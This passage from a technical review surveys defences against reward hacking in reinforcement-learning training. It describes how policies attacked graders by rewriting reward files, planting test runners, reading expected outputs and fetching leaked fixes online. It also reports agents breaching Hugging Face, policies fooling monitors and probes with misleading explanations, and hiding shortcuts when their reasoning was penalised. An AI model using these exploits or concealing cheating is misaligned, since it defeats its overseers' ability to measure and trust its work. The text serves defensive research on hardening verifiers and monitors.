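A verifier that tests programs has to run code the policy wrote, and that code can attack the verifier. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, treat all such code as potentially hostile. Their benchmark has 69 programming projects, each with 5 to 15 steps. After each step, the verifier does the following:

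1. It copies the agent's work into a separate container, an isolated software environment.
2. It rebuilds the program from source code and ignores any finished program the agent left behind.
3. It runs the code under a restricted account that can neither write the reward file nor read the expected outputs.
4. It ends the agent's processes before computing the reward.
5. It gives a reward of 0 if the build fails, grading runs out of time, or a group of tests runs fewer cases than it should.

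Without the last rule, an agent could pass by stopping the tests it would otherwise fail.

Zeng and colleagues attacked early versions of their own verifiers to find out which protections they needed. Some of the attacks worked:

| Attack | Result | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| A background process rewrote the reward file | Step passed | The score travels through a channel the agent cannot write to |
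| A planted test runner reported every test as passing | Step passed | The grader's own test runner takes precedence |
| A program read the expected outputs from disk | 62 of 133 cases passed | Only the administrator account can read the outputs |
| A cache returned stored results for repeated inputs | 194-fold speed-up (38-fold for the reference solution) | The inputs change on every timed call |

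Isolation would not have stopped the cache attack, which never touched the grader. The team tested each new check against the attack that prompted it and against the reference solutions. These tests show that the known attacks no longer work, but a new attack could still succeed.

Teams that train models use similar measures. Reflection AI, for example, uses a separate grading environment and a second judge. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents with a mixture of tasks, describes isolating and restoring the test files so that the policy's changes to them cannot affect the final score.

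The same separation could protect a cache of web pages from the policy, though not from falsehoods already in it.

### Removing leaked answers and closing the network

An isolated grader still rewards a copied solution. *Maco-RL* found that policies copied solutions during training, for instance from a finished implementation in a leftover build folder. It removed these build leftovers, duplicate source folders, installed copies of the project and any version history that revealed the fix.

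*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, found that the model also fetched answers from the internet. When it had to fix a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool, it installed a newer release and read the corrected code. On other tasks it downloaded the current source file or read the public discussion of the bug. Xiaomi cut the containers off from the outside network and deleted logs, caches and later versions of each project.

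OpenAI tightened its network controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the company began separating higher-risk work from the internet and limiting how far an intruder could get from one compromised workload. It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services, like those its agents had used to leave each other notes. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that by November its frontier training ran with no live internet access and its strongest models continually tested the containment.

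A policy with no route to the internet cannot edit a public page that its verifier reads. But a policy learning to do research needs something to search. DR Tulu's policy used live search throughout training, so a similar project that blocked internet access would have to switch to a snapshot or to a search service inside the developer's network.

### How much hardening helps

Thaman measured the effect of such precautions by running the same benchmark with and without them. The ordinary version followed common practice and kept grading scripts and related data in the agent's workspace. The hardened version restricted file access, checked each step, randomized intermediate outputs, and used a stricter grader that protected its files and rejected anything it could not parse.

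Across all models and tasks, the share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Models correctly completed 83.2% of tasks before and 82.8% after, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Tightening the grader was the most effective single measure, reducing exploits by 41.5%. Restricting file access reduced them by 36.9%. In the log task, OpenAI's o3 had copied its answers from a folder of grading data, but it solved the problem honestly once the folder was gone.

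These were tests of finished models, and the remaining 0.8% exploit rate could matter more in training. *MiMo-V2.6* describes batches of about 25,000 rollouts. At that rate, each batch would contain about 200 exploits, and some of them would probably earn a reward. Thaman also expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits.

The MiMo engineers also hardened their environments before training. They had an agent search the environments for exploits, fixed what it found, and repeated the search. The agent found many exploits that the engineers had not seen in training, and weaknesses remained even after repeated rounds of fixes. The engineers stopped only when the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

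Some cheating still occurred in the final training run, though confirmed cases stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout. A policy may therefore find an exploit that an attacker missed. Rajan cites a similar loop of attacks and fixes that reduced the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.9% to 12.1%.

### Repairing weak tests

These defences don't help when the tests accept wrong code. In the first version of the audit described earlier, Rajan reported automatically repairing 9 of 11 hackable tasks for $3.60. Gupta and Joshi repeat this figure, which turned out to be wrong.

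In that repair process, a language model wrote new tests, the system discarded any test that the official fix failed, and a judge model decided whether the rest would block the wrong patches. Rajan later ran the tests instead of relying on the judge, and found that three of the 11 tasks had never been hackable and only two of the other eight had been repaired.

A file mix-up was partly responsible, because it led most of the new tests to target the wrong patches. But the judge was unreliable even without the mix-up. Another run targeted the intended patches but did not check the new tests against the official fix. In that run, the judge reported seven successful repairs, and execution confirmed one. Over four runs, Rajan could check 61 of the judge's claims that a test blocked an incorrect patch, and only 31 were true.

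Rajan now counts a repair only if the official fix passes the new test and the known wrong patch fails it. The process produced tests that meet this standard for 290 of 324 wrong patches in SWE-smith's training data. Other wrong patches may still pass these tests.

Even extensive manual repair can leave many gaps in a benchmark's tests. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark and found wrong patches that passed on 23 of them.

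There is less evidence on whether better tests produce better models. Rajan cites one project, *Arctic-SWE*, that reported gains from training on strengthened tests, but in Zhang's experiment on short Python problems, weak tests had done little harm. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites in that experiment would remove about half of the false positives.

Cleaning the demonstrations used before reinforcement learning can also help. In the number game where 1.2% of the demonstrations contained cheats, selecting demonstrations with the exact check instead of the flawed test removed the cheating that models had learned from them. This would be a useful precaution against careless or malicious data suppliers, but it requires a check they cannot influence.

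### Using a trusted check on some steps

If an exact check is too resource-intensive to run at every training step, a developer can run it at some of them. Egashira and colleagues tried this with the arithmetic task in which they had planted flaws in the verifier. Using the exact verifier on every tenth step mostly solved the problem when the flaw made the model stop improving, but only slowed the collapse when the flaw made performance collapse. Preventing the collapse required the exact verifier on every second step.

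In most cases, the models kept the habit that the flawed verifier rewarded but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The flawed verifier then accepted every answer, so only the steps with the exact verifier still affected the models, and those rewarded correct answers.

A poisoned page could be harder to overcome, because no answer would satisfy both verifiers. Suppose the page makes the ordinary verifier accept only 28 July for the Treaty of Versailles, while the trusted one accepts only 28 June. If the trusted verifier scores a fraction f of the attempts at this question, the average value of J is

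J = f × 1 + (1 − f) × (−1) = 2f − 1

This is positive only if f is above one half. So under Rad and colleagues' theory, to move the policy towards the true date, the developer would need to use the trusted check on more than half of the attempts.

Occasional checks might also miss the question altogether. If it comes up four times during training and a random tenth of the steps use the trusted verifier, the chance that the trusted verifier never checks the question is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

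Developers could make better use of a trusted verifier by choosing which questions it checks. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on training without answer keys in which researchers obtained correct labels for 20% of the problems. The labels prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random. For search-based rewards, a developer might target questions with few or conflicting sources, although nobody has tested this. Like decoupled approval, the method works only if the developer has a source of accurate scores.

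### Penalizing or discarding suspicious rollouts

A monitor is a program or model that looks for cheating, separately from the verifier that scores the task. Training can use its warnings in different ways. Suppose two of eight rollouts pass their tests, one of them by cheating. With no monitor, both have an advantage of +1.73. If the monitor catches the cheat, the developer has two main options:

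- **Set its reward to 0.** The honest rollout's advantage rises to +2.65 and the cheat's falls to −0.38, so training discourages the cheat.
- **Discard it.** The honest rollout has an advantage of +2.45 among the remaining seven. Training neither encourages nor discourages the cheat.

*MiMo-V2.6* uses the first approach. A grading model compares the rollouts in a group, can inspect the code and run further tests, and sets the reward to 0 when it confirms that a solution depends on a leaked answer. The figure of less than 2% cheating counts these confirmed cases. On its own, it doesn't show that the method worked, because it would also stay low if the policy had learned to hide its cheating from the grader.

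In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) could tell these possibilities apart because they knew exactly when the policy had cheated in their main experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in which it could overwrite the tests, repeating each experiment ten times. Their two monitors were a judge model that read the program and a probe, a small classifier that looks for signs of cheating in the policy's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text.

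Most runs still ended in cheating when the policy received a simple penalty each time either monitor raised an alarm. The policy fooled the judge with harmless-looking explanations. The share of cheats with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% without monitoring to 29% with the judge, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Some programs printed a message that all tests had passed.

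The monitors' accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they would work. Wong and colleagues compared them with artificial monitors that had access to the correct verdict but gave the wrong one at random. An artificial monitor that was right 70% of the time did as well as the real ones or better, because its errors followed no pattern that the policy could exploit. With a 90% accurate artificial monitor, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

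Adding more judges may not help much, because the tricks that fooled one judge mostly fooled the others. In three runs where the original judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, although all of the judges had similar accuracy beforehand.

Small or infrequent penalties did not prevent cheating. Large penalties suppressed it better but increased the policy's incentive to evade the monitor. When the penalty was largest and rose with the monitor's suspicion score, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers.

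Using easier problems reduced cheating, even without a monitor. All ten runs cheated on the hard problems, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. This fits the experiments in which policies cheated most when they could earn little reward honestly.

Wong and colleagues then applied their best ideas together to two other tasks. In one, a medical chatbot could earn some reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The improved monitors reduced the rate of such agreement by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole.

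In the other task, the policy wrote biographies and was rewarded for both the number of facts and their accuracy. Without a monitor, it learned to invent details. A stronger judge, set to raise alarms more readily, eliminated the fabrication, but the probe reduced it by only 9 points. The probe had caught 68% of the fabrications in its own training data but only about 30% of those the policy produced. This task resembles the factuality rewards discussed earlier, although the experiment did not involve poisoned evidence.

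### Discounting rollouts by their activations

Wu and Tang had more success with activations. They used pairs of contrasting sentences to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to taking a shortcut. During training, they scored each rollout by how strongly its activations pointed in that direction, and lowered the advantage of high-scoring rollouts.

Gupta and Joshi report that, in their experiment with rewritable LeetCode tests, this defence reduced Phi-4-mini's cheating from 99.9% to 24.9% of attempts. The share of problems it solved honestly rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. A copy that never had write access to the tests solved 15.2%, so removing write access worked better. Suppressing the shortcut direction while the model generated answers, without changing the training, reduced cheating only to 72.3%.

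Wong and colleagues' experiment with probes shows how such a method could fail. The policy first found cheats that the probe did not detect, and later its activations shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score. An ordinary penalty was enough to cause this shift, though the policy received no other information about the probe.

Discarding flagged rollouts instead of penalizing them prevented the shift in activations, but the policy could still use cheats that the probe had never recognized. Discarding did not help when the monitor was a judge model. The two studies used different models and probes, so they do not show why Wu and Tang's policy cheated less. Wu and Tang also tested only one kind of exploit, and their runs may have been too short for a policy to learn to evade their method.

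### Safeguard or another target

Developers disagree about whether a monitor's findings should affect the reward. The case against using them is strongest when the monitor reads the policy's reasoning. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's researchers had seen a similar effect earlier.

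An experiment by Drori and colleagues, cited by Wong and colleagues, suggests that penalizing only the final output can also make the written reasoning less revealing. Even before any such penalty, a monitor that relies on the reasoning misses some cheating. Among the exploits that Thaman recorded from models with visible reasoning, 28% came with no explicit justification.

One answer is to use monitors for investigation and keep their findings out of the reward. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes classifiers that check a model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the findings do not affect the reward, training gives the policy no direct incentive to evade the classifiers. The MiMo engineers similarly audited rollouts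 regularly to find and close loopholes. Closing a loophole removes an opportunity to cheat and does not reward the policy for concealment.

The case for using monitors in training is that an unpunished cheat earns a reward, so GRPO will reinforce it until somebody fixes the flaw. The improved monitors in Wong and colleagues' experiments show that a penalty can work, as does an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, in which researchers fine-tuned a judge to resist phrases that had fooled it. The average number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight runs that had collapsed did so again. But a new search still found phrases that fooled the strengthened judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

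These results support penalizing cheats that developers can confirm from files, commands or further tests, and keeping the policy's written reasoning out of the reward, but the evidence is still thin. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each with a single task or a few models. Wong and colleagues conclude that none of their methods fully prevented cheating without reducing performance, and that monitoring cannot replace careful design of the environment.

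A monitor for cheating would also have little to detect in a source-poisoning attack, because a policy that repeats a date planted in a source has not tampered with or disguised anything. The monitor could flag the date only if it had a better source for it than the verifier did.
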